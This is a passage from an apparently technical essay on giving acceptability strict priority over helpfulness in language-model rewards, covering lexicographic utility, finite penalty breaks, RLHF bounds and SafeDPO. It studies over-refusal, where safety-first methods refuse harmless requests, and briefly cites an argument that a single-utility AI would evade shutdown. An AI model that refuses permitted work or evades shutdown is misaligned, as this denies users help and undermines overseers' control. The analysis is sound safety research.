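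Every interval contains a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers), so we can pick one from each. Because the intervals don't overlap, each safety level gets a different rational number. But all the rational numbers fit in a single endless list, and no such list can contain every number between 0 and 1. There are too few rational numbers for all the safety levels, so *f* cannot exist.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out that no mapping from a square to a line preserves the lexicographic order, even though the square and the line have the same number of points.

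Debreu's theorem also helps explain why the per-rater bound rises with the number of raters. With *n* equally weighted raters, the rejection share has *n* + 1 possible values, so the break has to separate *n* + 1 bands. As *n* grows, the share becomes more like a continuous measure of safety, and the required break grows without limit.

With a finite *M*, the score *w* + *Ms* still ranks the safer output higher whenever two outputs differ in safety by more than 1/*M*. If *M* is 100, welfare can decide the order only when the difference is a hundredth or less. This may be better than a strict order, because continuous safety estimates are almost never exactly equal, so welfare would almost never affect a strict ranking. A strict rule would rank a useless answer above an excellent one because of a difference in the sixth decimal place, which may be only estimation error.

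The developer can instead round safety scores to a few levels, which makes ties common and a finite break sufficient. But rounding brings back the sudden jumps of a threshold. If the boundary is at 0.8, answers that score 0.799 and 0.801 fall on different levels.

### Finite weights for strict priorities

Planning and scheduling problems often have several goals in strict order of importance. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*, by Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev, describes two established ways to handle them. The *preemptive* method finds the best value for the top goal, holds it there while optimising the second, and continues down the list. The *nonpreemptive* method combines the goals into one weighted sum, with weights set by a number *M*. *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983), by Sherali and Soyster, is the standard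 reference on how the two methods are related. For linear problems with a bounded set of options, there is always a finite *M* for which the weighted sum gives the same solution as the strict priorities.

This is consistent with Debreu, even though a linear problem can have a continuous range of options, because the weighted sum is only used to find the best option and may put the rest in the wrong order. In a linear problem, at least one best option lies at a corner of the region of possible options. There are finitely many corners, so a finite weight is enough to rank them correctly.

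Suppose that a developer can raise an output's welfare from 0 to 1, and that each point of welfare costs a tenth of a point of safety, so that *s* = 1 − 0.1*w*. Putting safety first means choosing *w* = 0. The weighted sum is

$$Ms + w = M + (1-0.1M)\,w,$$

which favours *w* = 0 only if *M* is larger than 10.

A finite weight can fail if the trade-off is curved. Suppose a welfare gain of *w* lowers safety by *w*², so that *s* = 1 − *w*². The first small gains in welfare then reduce safety very little. The weighted sum is highest at *w* = 1/(2*M*), which is above zero for every finite *M*, so maximizing it always gives up some safety, though not much. With *M* = 10, safety falls from 1 to 0.9975.

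For linear problems, Sugishita and Carvalho give an explicit weight that is always large enough. It is three times the product of two numbers, one computed from the coefficients of the constraints and the other from the coefficients of the goals. In the straight-line example, once we write the constraint in whole numbers, their formula gives 30, three times the weight required. Unlike earlier bounds, theirs stays the same when the limits in the constraints change, such as when a budget rises from 100 to 200.

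Cococcioni and colleagues warn that finding a suitable *M* can take longer than solving for each goal in turn. They propose giving the lower goals infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Their algorithm calculates with these weights directly and solved a test problem with ten goals in 29 steps. Debreu's theorem concerns ordinary numbers, so it doesn't apply to infinitesimals, and Rizza uses number systems that include them to construct utility functions for the lexicographic order of the plane. However, standard software for training language models uses ordinary numbers. To get the same effect, a developer would have to store safety and welfare separately and compare outputs on safety first, then welfare.

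### Several tiers of unacceptability

A developer may have more than one yes-or-no test, for example whether an answer is dangerous, then illegal, then insulting. If more important tests always take priority, and welfare counts only when two outputs have the same results on every test, each break must exceed the sum of all the less important breaks plus a full point of welfare. The least important test therefore needs a break just over 1, the next just over 2, and the one above that just over 4. With ten tests, the largest break is over 512. The breaks double because each added test doubles the number of combinations of passes and failures, reaching 1,024 with ten tests, and every combination needs its own band of scores.

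The deductions grow faster if each test counts rejections. With 25 raters, three tests need deductions of just over 1, 26 and 676 points per rejection. An output that every rater rejects on all three tests loses more than 17,000 points.

Smaller breaks are enough if each output is assigned to one category according to its most serious failure. Ten categories of unacceptable output then need breaks of just over 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The drawback is that a dangerous answer and one that is both dangerous and insulting receive the same break, so their order depends on welfare.

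### Rounding

In exact arithmetic, a break far above the bound does no harm. But computers round, and developers often train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but low precision. It has 128 equally spaced values between 1 and 2, about 0.008 apart, and the same number between 64 and 128, where they are 0.5 apart.

Suppose an answer passes only if everyone accepts it, so both the dangerous answer A (mean 0.64) and the refusal C (mean 0.28) fail. With a collective break of 100, their scores are −99.36 and −99.72, but bfloat16 rounds both to −99.5. With a break of 2, the scores are −1.36 and −1.72, which remain clearly distinct in bfloat16. A collective break should therefore be comfortably above 1, but not a hundred times larger.

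With a per-rater break, a developer can't always choose a small *M*. For 1,000 raters, the guarantee requires an *M* above 1,000, so outputs that most raters reject have scores below −500. At magnitudes between 512 and 1,024, bfloat16 values are 4 points apart, while one rejection lowers the score by only about 1 point. An output with 600 rejections can therefore receive the same score as one with 601, so rounding hides a difference in acceptability as well as in welfare. Calculating the scores in a 32-bit format solves this, because values in that range are less than a ten-thousandth of a point apart. The developer has to keep the scores in that format until she has compared the outputs, since converting them to bfloat16 earlier would bring the ties back.

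## Does a correct ranking stop a model from producing unacceptable outputs?

A correct ranking doesn't stop a model from producing unacceptable outputs. A ranking compares finished outputs, but a trained model produces each output with some probability. A finite break in reward between acceptable and unacceptable outputs can make the unacceptable ones very rare if training works well and the reward model classifies them correctly, but it can't reduce their probability to zero. If the reward model scores an unacceptable output as acceptable, a break of any size won't help.

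### A finite break puts a price on risk

Training maximises the average score of the outputs that a policy produces. If a share *p* of them is unacceptable, a collective break of *M* points lowers the average by *pM*:

$$\text{average score} \;=\; \text{average welfare} \;-\; p\,M.$$

A policy that produces an unacceptable output with probability *p* scores higher than one that never does whenever its gain in average welfare exceeds the expected penalty, *pM*. With *M* = 100 and a gain of 0.5, the risky policy scores higher at any *p* below 0.5%. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could then give almost 5,000 unacceptable answers daily and still score higher than one that gives none.

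A break of *M* = 1.01 is enough to rank outputs correctly, but it would justify up to a 49% risk of an unacceptable output for a welfare gain of half a point. To rule out every risk above one in a million, whatever the gain, *M* has to be at least a million.

A policy that always identified acceptable answers correctly could give the best one every time without risking an unacceptable output. The trade-off arises when acceptability depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, a parent may ask what dose of a medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's weight, and a dose that suits one child may be dangerous for a lighter one. The model can name a dose that may be wrong, or give general advice that is safer but less useful.

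Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a journey whose shortest route crosses an unsafe region. If the planner adds a finite penalty for the part of the route inside the region, the best route still cuts through it. Under a lexicographic rule, the best route avoids the region entirely.

### The continuity axiom

Accepting small risks is a feature of every method that maximises the expected value of a single number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed why in their theory of expected utility. They considered *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A policy's possible answers to a prompt form a lottery in this sense. Their theorem, as Shakerinava and colleagues restate it, uses four axioms about a person's preferences:

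- **Completeness:** she can compare any two lotteries, even if she finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes *p* at least as much as *q*, and *q* at least as much as *r*, she likes *p* at least as much as *r*.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers.
- **Continuity:** if *p* is better than *q* and *q* is better than *r*, some mixture of *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*.

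Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when we can give each outcome a number so that preferred lotteries have higher expected numbers. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Archimedean axiom* (2011) explains the continuity axiom, under its other name, as a willingness to accept a tiny chance of something very bad if the reward is high enough.

In the medicine example, suppose that at least 80% of the raters must accept an answer. The correct answer B (welfare 0.58) and the refusal C (0.28) pass, and the dangerous answer A (0.64) fails. With a penalty of *M* = 100, a policy that gives B 99.7% of the time and A 0.3% of the time scores about the same as one that always refuses. With *M* = 2, the policy can give A about 15% of the time and still match that score.

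Under a strict lexicographic rule, no mixture of A and B ties with the refusal, because any mixture that contains A, however little, ranks below the refusal, while B alone ranks above it. The rule therefore violates continuity, and no finite score can reproduce its ranking of all lotteries.

People dispute whether a rational person must accept continuity. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* points out that, on a harsh reading, continuity requires someone who prefers green socks to red ones to give up some small chance of immortality to get the green ones. Its author sees nothing irrational in refusing. But people who drive to a shop for socks accept a small risk of death, so continuity describes much of ordinary life fairly well.

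### Expected utility without continuity

In 1954, Hausner worked out what remains of the theory without the continuity assumption. His chapter appeared in *Decision Processes*, the same volume as Debreu's theorem. Suppes, reviewing the volume in 1955, counted Hausner's result among the definitive ones. Fishburn later derived it more simply in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971).

Hausner dropped continuity but kept completeness, transitivity and independence. He proved that expected utility can still represent the preferences, but each outcome may need a list of numbers instead of one. To compare two lotteries, we take the expected value of each entry and compare the resulting lists lexicographically. So a developer who gives up continuity can still use expected values, as long as she scores acceptability and welfare separately.

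The theorem does not fix how many columns she needs. Shakerinava and colleagues give a simple condition under which two are enough. They suppose that one outcome, written $o^\dagger$, is critically unsafe, and add an axiom called *Safety First*. For any two lotteries *p* and *q* over safe outcomes, and any probability ε above zero,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q,$$

where ≺ means "is worse than". Even the best safe lottery becomes worse than the worst one once it includes the slightest chance of disaster. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries, assume continuity only among safe ones, and require at least two safe outcomes to differ in value.

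Their theorem shows that preferences meet these conditions exactly when we can score outcomes with two numbers:

$$u(o)=\begin{cases}(0,\;u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe,}\\ (-1,\;0) & \text{if } o \text{ is unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

Here *u′* is an ordinary utility that represents welfare. The average of the left-hand number is minus the probability of an unsafe outcome. Policies are therefore ranked first by safety, and by the welfare of their safe outputs only when their risk is exactly the same.

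Safety First is an axiom about perfectly safe lotteries, but with independence it also settles the order of risky ones. Suppose one policy has a 1% risk of disaster and another has a 2% risk. Both contain a 1% chance of disaster, and independence lets us remove this common part from each. This leaves a perfectly safe lottery for the first policy and a lottery with a 1-in-99 chance of disaster for the second. By Safety First, the safe lottery is better, so the policy with the 1% risk is better too.

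Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, had proved a theorem of nearly the same form for infinitely good outcomes. His version allows several levels of such outcomes, each incomparably better than the one below. His main historical example is Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs every earthly gain.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theory to sequences of events, such as the turns of a conversation. This takes one more axiom, *memorylessness*: past events don't change preferences about the future, except that nothing matters after an event that ends the sequence. If *e* is a safe event that doesn't end the sequence, and τ is what follows it, the utility is

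$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\Big(u_1(\tau),\;\big(1+u_1(\tau)\big)\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\Big).$$

The event earns a reward *r*, and the positive factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Since $u_1$ is minus the probability of a later disaster, $1+u_1$ is the probability of staying safe. A good answer worth 0.6 counts for 0.54 if there is a 10% chance that the rest of the conversation turns unsafe.

They also prove that under strict priority, if the number of situations is finite and later rewards count for less than earlier ones, there is a policy that never acts at random and is best from every starting point. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same property. When a developer instead caps average harm, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the process starts.

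Skalse, Hammond and colleagues had already described a family of learning algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and proved that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. Shakerinava and colleagues still consider this kind of optimisation difficult. They add that a simpler single reward may be enough for a particular task if the environment is known and fixed.

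Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for strict priority using the example of an instruction to shut down. An AI system that maximises one ordinary utility ought to evade shutdown whenever evading it to finish a task has higher utility. They propose giving the shutdown instruction priority over every task, so that no task is valuable enough to justify evasion. This is a persuasive account of what the developer should want, but it leaves open how to train a language model to have such preferences.

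### Would strict priority mean refusing everything?

The main objection to strict priority is that the smallest gain in safety overrides any amount of welfare. If refusals are always acceptable, a policy that refuses every request ranks above one that helps a billion people but gives one of them an unacceptable answer. Investors who put safety first face a similar problem. Under Roy's criterion of 1952, which *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) discusses as a classical example, an investor minimises the probability of falling below a disaster threshold. She would therefore choose the asset least likely to ruin her, however little it earned.

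*VNM expected utility theory* makes the related point that, under Hausner's theory, lower priorities count only in the rare case where a person knows she can't distinguish her options on the higher ones. Otherwise she should keep thinking about the higher ones. The most plausible exception it gives is someone who must choose between two eBay auctions for socks that are about to close, and has no time to work out which colour is better for her chances of immortality.

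Refusals can be unacceptable too. If raters reject a refusal to help the parent of a sick child, a policy that refuses everything is no longer safe. But if they accept a refusal to suggest a recipe because it is merely useless, strict priority still favours refusing over suggesting a recipe with a one-in-a-billion chance of poisoning someone.

A better reply is to set a tolerance. The developer chooses a level of safety τ that is good enough, treats all policies at or above it as equally safe, and compares them on welfare. In symbols, she ranks policies lexicographically by

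$$\Big(\min\big(\tau,\;P(\text{acceptable})\big),\;\;\text{average welfare}\Big).$$

If the safety score is capped at τ = 99.99%, policies with risks of one in a billion and one in 20,000 tie on safety, and the more helpful one ranks higher. A policy with a risk of one in 5,000 still ranks below both. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this kind of cap for self-driving cars, in a version of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action. Wray and colleagues (2015) instead used *slack*, which lets a policy fall short of the best attainable value by up to a set amount.

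A tolerance removes the reason to refuse everything, but the best policy will often take all the risk allowed. With τ at 99.99%, up to 100 answers in a million could be unacceptable. A tolerance can also break the independence axiom. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, and a helpful policy with a 1% risk beats a cautious one with none. If an unrelated fault spoils 1% of all outputs under either policy, the cautious policy just meets the limit and the helpful one exceeds it, so the cautious policy now ranks higher. The developer therefore can't assess one source of risk in isolation, though I would not call the reversal irrational, since the fault has used up the allowed risk.

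*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the equation behind Q-learning doesn't hold for lexicographic problems, so the thresholded version lacks the usual theoretical guarantees. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* says its algorithm suits only problems that tolerate small local imperfections in the policy.

A finite break also keeps the model from refusing everything. With *M* = 10,000, the developer accepts a risk of one in 10,000 for a full point of welfare, and one in 100,000 for a tenth of a point. The permitted risk therefore depends on the benefit, whereas a fixed tolerance permits the same risk whatever the benefit. But a finite break is harder to check, because a regulator can more easily compare a failure rate with a stated limit than judge whether *M* should be 10,000 or 20,000.

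### How rare training can make unacceptable outputs

The RLHF objective given earlier penalizes moving away from the reference model with strength 1/β. From here on, β denotes the strength itself, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

For a given prompt, let *s*(*y*) be the score of output *y*, with any break already subtracted. The developer maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,s(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

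To find the best policy, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(*s*/β) and dividing by the total *Z*, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $s(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and it becomes

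$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) both start from this formula.

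Now suppose that welfare has a range of *R*. The multiplier for an unacceptable output is at most exp((highest welfare − *M*)/β), and for an acceptable one it is at least exp(lowest welfare/β). Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{P(\text{unacceptable})}{P(\text{acceptable})}\;\le\;\text{reference odds}\times e^{-(M-R)/\beta}.$$

If one in ten reference outputs is unacceptable, the reference odds are 1 to 9. With β = 0.1 and *R* = 1, a break of about 2.2 brings the odds below one in a million. Every further 0.23 points cuts the bound by a factor of ten, but no finite break brings it to zero. The break needed depends heavily on β:

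| β | Odds below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 19.5 |

In practice the odds may be far lower than the bound. Suppose the reference model gives the dangerous answer A 10% of the time, the correct answer B 50% and the refusal C 40%. With β = 0.1 and no break, training raises A's share to 26%, because A has the highest welfare score. If the collective verdict rejects only A, a break of 2.2 lowers A's share to about one in ten billion.

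A break of 2.2 works so well here, even though a break of 100 justified a 0.5% risk earlier, because the bound assumes no uncertainty in the reward model about which outputs are unacceptable. If an answer has a 1% chance of being unacceptable, a break of 2.2 lowers its expected score by only 0.022 points, which a slight gain in helpfulness will offset.

The bound also applies to each prompt separately. Some users write prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. If 99.9% of the reference model's answers to such a prompt are unacceptable, the odds of an unacceptable answer are 999 to 1, and a break of 2.2 guarantees only that the unacceptable share falls to about 0.6%. If the reference model never gives an acceptable answer, the odds stay infinite, because multiplying a probability of zero by any number leaves it at zero.

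Real training may also stop well short of π\*. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer harmful prompts safely, using two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Even after a wide search for good settings, both algorithms achieved only a fraction of the reward gain possible at the same distance from the reference model. The exponential bound therefore describes ideal training, and a developer has to measure how often her own model fails.

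### Unacceptable outputs that the reward model misses

The break applies only to outputs that the reward model recognises as unacceptable. Suppose again that 10% of reference outputs are unacceptable, and the reward model misses 5% of those. The missed outputs make up 0.5% of the total. An infinite break removes all the others, which leaves the 90% that are acceptable and the 0.5% that slipped through. If both kinds have the same welfare scores, the share of unacceptable outputs is

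$$\frac{0.5}{90+0.5}\approx 0.55\%.$$

That is about one answer in 180, and a larger break won't reduce it. Wrongly rejecting acceptable outputs raises the share slightly. If the reward model also rejects a fifth of them, the acceptable outputs that pass fall to 72% of all outputs while the missed unacceptable ones stay at 0.5%, so the unacceptable share of what passes rises to 0.69%.

The bigger danger is that the missed outputs score well on welfare, because training then makes them more common. With β = 0.1, if they score 0.2 higher than the acceptable outputs, training multiplies their odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and 3.9% of the policy's outputs are unacceptable. If they score 0.3 higher, 10% are unacceptable, so the policy fails as often as the reference model did, even with an infinite break. Such differences are plausible, because a confident answer with a subtle error may read better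 than a careful one.

A developer can't solve this by changing β. Lowering β weakens the pull towards the reference model, which makes a finite break more effective against the unacceptable outputs the reward model detects, but also favours those it misses and scores highly. If the missed outputs lead by 0.2, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises their share from 3.9% to 23%. At β = 1 their share is only 0.67%, but the policy improves much less in welfare and needs a break of 12.6 for the same one-in-a-million bound. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, in general, the effect of an error in the reward grows exponentially as β shrinks.

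They also prove that averaging the scores of *n* reward models reduces the loss from reward errors in proportion to 1/√*n*. The proof assumes that each model's errors average out to zero. If all the models learned from raters who overlooked the same danger, such as a lethal dose, that assumption fails and averaging won't correct the error.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use the scores without training the policy. In *best-of-n sampling*, the reference model generates *n* answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This method requires only a correct ranking, so any penalty for unacceptability larger than the range of welfare scores is enough.

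Even with a correct ranking, best-of-n sampling returns an unacceptable output when all *n* candidates are unacceptable. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of being unacceptable, all six out of six will be unacceptable about once in a million times. But a failure rate that averages 10% can vary widely between prompts. If the reference model always fails on one prompt in ten and never on the rest, best-of-n sampling leaves the failure rate at 10% for every *n*. On a prompt where 99% of the model's answers are unacceptable, 100 candidates all fail 37% of the time, and getting that below 1% takes 459 candidates. Sending a prepared refusal when no candidate is acceptable solves this, provided that a refusal is acceptable for that prompt.

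The method takes more computing time, because the model must generate *n* answers every time a user asks for one. But it makes good use of the reward. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues with up to 10,000 candidates, it came close to the theoretical limit at every distance from the reference model. Mroueh proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that this distance is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This bound is 0.96 for six candidates and only 3.6 for 100.

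More candidates also give the reward model more chances to make a mistake. In the example where missed outputs make up 0.5% of the total, suppose they always score highest. One of them then wins whenever any appear among the candidates, which happens 3% of the time with six candidates and 39% with 100. However, best-of-n sampling can multiply an output's probability by at most *n*, whereas training with β = 0.1 can multiply the odds of one output against another by about 22,000 if their welfare scores differ by a full point.

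## How is a break taught to a reward model or a language model?

A developer can teach a model to favour acceptable outputs by training it on pairs in which the acceptable output is always labelled as better. Teaching it a break of a chosen size is harder, because the gap it learns depends on how many labels are wrong, which formula the training uses and when training stops. The gap may also shrink on outputs that weren't in the training data.

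### What comparisons leave out

In the medicine example, suppose that 90% of raters prefer the correct answer B to the refusal C, and 90% prefer C to the dangerous answer A. Suppose also that raters split the same way over three birthday poems written for another prompt. For each prompt, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores each answer about 2.2 points above the next best. The scores don't show that the lowest answer is a dangerous dose in one case and a dull poem in the other.

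A cut-off score wouldn't help, because comparisons fix only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A score of 3 could mean an excellent poem for one prompt and a dangerous dose for another. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LEGEND* that comparisons can also leave the degree of harm unclear. If raters find one answer less harmful than two others, we still don't know which of those two is more harmful.

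The developer therefore needs a separate label for each output, such as the collective verdict. Most of the safety experiments below use PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that has such labels. Each entry contains a prompt, two answers, judgments of which answer is more helpful and which is safer, and a safe-or-unsafe label for each answer. A developer can use the labels to give the scores a zero point, by adding a term to the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises:

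$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)\big)\ \text{ if } y \text{ is acceptable},\qquad -\log\sigma\big(-r(x,y)\big)\ \text{ if it is not.}$$

This pushes acceptable outputs above zero and unacceptable ones below it, whatever the prompt. Dai and colleagues set the zero point of their harm score this way.

### Clinicians' votes and their safety ratings

Separate labels would matter less if raters always preferred the safer answer. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested whether medical experts do. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 choices between pairs of answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A negative rating means the clinician found the content unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable.

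For 5,168 of the comparisons, the study set each clinician's choice beside her own ratings of the two answers:

| Criterion | Chose the lower-rated answer | Rated both the same | Chose the higher-rated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |

In 19.8% of these votes, the clinician rated the answer she chose no higher than the other on any safety criterion. These criteria included clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty if she had rated them.

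Most of the votes without a safety advantage on a given criterion are ties, so it doesn't follow that a fifth of the votes favoured the more dangerous answer. A tie can be between two equally safe answers or two equally harmful ones. But a developer who sees only the vote can't tell whether the choice was between two good answers or two dangerous ones.

Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. The fit was 0.588 for the first group of features and 0.551 for the second, where 0 means no better than a model without these features. The comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians, because an incomplete medical answer can itself be unsafe.

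The ranking of models shows a larger discrepancy. GPT-OSS 120B was the clinicians' favourite, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were negative, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models didn't all answer the same cases, so harder questions may explain some of this difference.

Elhassan and colleagues also tried reversing a clinician's vote whenever she had rated the losing answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. When they recalculated the ranking, several cautious models moved up. However, this correction also reverses the choice of an answer rated +1 over one rated +2, even though the clinician found both acceptable. A rule based on acceptability votes would not change that choice.

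### Label noise limits the gap

Suppose that the developer compares acceptable outputs with unacceptable ones, and a share ε of the comparisons name the wrong winner. If the reward model puts a gap *d* between the two kinds of output, its average loss is

$$L(d)=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d).$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d)-(1-\varepsilon)$, so the loss is lowest where σ(*d*) equals 1 − ε. Solving for the gap gives

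$$d=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

If 2% of the labels are wrong, the gap settles near ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. The formula doesn't include the developer's intended *M*, so the model would learn a gap of about 3.9 whether she intended a break of 10 or 1,000. With 5% of the labels wrong the gap is 2.9, and with 0.1% it is 6.9. A gap of 10 would require no more than about one error in 22,000 comparisons.

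Genuine disagreement among raters has the same effect as error. In the clinical study, when two answers had different harmlessness ratings, clinicians chose the more harmless one 54 times for every 4 they chose the other. A single gap fitted to those votes would be ln(54/4), or about 2.6.

A collective break of 3.9 is large enough only if it exceeds the range of welfare, which the reward model learns on the same scale. If 98% of raters also prefer the best acceptable answer to the worst acceptable one, that range is 3.9 too, so the break is too small.

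The calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish wrong labels from right ones. A large model may memorise individual errors, reversing the gap on those pairs and widening it on the rest. If no label is wrong, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum, so the final gap depends on when the developer stops training.

### The margin loss

A developer can widen the gap by building a margin *m* into the loss:

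$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)-m\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the winner of the comparison and $y^-$ the loser. Suppose that an acceptable answer already leads by 3 points. Without a margin the loss is only 0.05, so training has little left to correct. With *m* = 5 the same lead gives a loss of 2.1, and each update pushes the scores apart about 19 times as hard. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a margin of 10 moves the best gap from 3.9 to about 13.9.

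To imitate a break, the developer should apply the margin only to pairs with one acceptable and one unacceptable output. If she applies it to every pair, the model can satisfy it by multiplying all its scores by the same number. This widens the gaps between acceptable outputs by the same factor, so the unacceptable outputs are no further down in relative terms.

The same loss can train a language model without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the formula for the best policy from the previous section, in which an output's score is β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels when we subtract one score from another. The developer can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss:

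$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Subtracting *m* inside the brackets adds a margin, as before.

Neither version guarantees the gap on new outputs. The loss covers only the training pairs, and a model may have separated those by a feature that merely accompanies safety. If most of the acceptable answers open with an apology, the model may learn to favour apologies, and a dangerous dose that followed an apology would then score well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report severe overfitting in safety training, meaning that learning from the training pairs carries over poorly to new cases. They connect it with an imbalance in how well the model understands the two answers in a pair. To know the size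 of the break, a developer has to measure it on outputs kept out of training.

### Relabelling pairs so that the safe answer wins

The simplest way to put acceptability first is to change which answer in each pair is labeled the winner. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) does this in a baseline called DPO-safe-first. If both answers are safe, the more helpful one wins. Otherwise, the more harmless one wins. This is a lexicographic rule for pairs, with unacceptable outputs ordered by severity. The rule sets which answer ranks higher, but the size of the gap between them depends on training.

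They trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on PKU-SafeRLHF and compared the baseline with Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues that penalises harm during reinforcement learning. The language model GPT-4o scored the results for harmlessness:

| Model | Safe-first | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.37 | 7.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.53 | 8.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.31 | 8.47 |

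A separate harm-scoring model also rated Safe RLHF less harmful on all three, though it came from the team that developed Safe RLHF. Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic language, rated the safe-first baseline less toxic on the two Llama models. Overall, correctly ordered pairs did not produce the safer model. But the two methods also use different training algorithms, so the relabelling may not be the cause.

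*SafeDPO*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), treats pairs of unsafe answers differently. It processes each pair as follows:

1. If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
2. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the safe answer becomes the winner.
3. If both answers are unsafe, the developer discards the pair.

The method then trains with the DPO loss and a margin, Δ, that applies only when the winner is safe and the loser is not.

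Kim and colleagues derive their method from an infinite break, giving every unsafe output a reward of minus infinity so that the best policy never produces one. A safe answer then beats an unsafe one in every comparison, which justifies swapping the winner and loser where the unsafe answer was preferred. They prove that training on the altered pairs has the same solution as the original problem with a strict ban on unsafe outputs. The proof assumes that the safety labels are correct and that the reference model gives safe answers some fixed minimum probability on every prompt.

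They also prove that the margin Δ doesn't change this ideal solution, because a safe answer already leads an unsafe one by an infinite amount. *BSO* (2026), a paper on a competing method, describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. Both accounts can be right, because real training never reaches an infinite gap, and Δ affects how large the gap gets. If errors reverse 2% of the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, even the ideal gap is finite, at roughly 3.9 + Δ. So SafeDPO puts safe answers first in the training data, but the trained model learns only a finite preference for them.

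A model learns nothing from discarded pairs about whether a slightly wrong dose is better than a lethal one. Prompts for which both answers are unsafe also drop out of training, and the model may need correction most on those prompts.

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 entries from PKU-SafeRLHF, then repeated the experiment with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained one model with DPO after removing every pair whose preferred answer was unsafe. They conclude that this filtering is not enough and that training has to make unsafe answers less likely. In their conference summary of the paper, they report that close to 100% of SafeDPO's answers were safe and acknowledge that the model became more conservative.

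Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on four sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful. DPO and SafeDPO were among the best at resisting harmful requests, but they also refused more of the harmless ones and gave poorer answers in general. Cherednichenko and Klypa's own competing method, also called Suan, did better on balance, but they had tuned its settings in their own experiments and used published defaults for the other methods.

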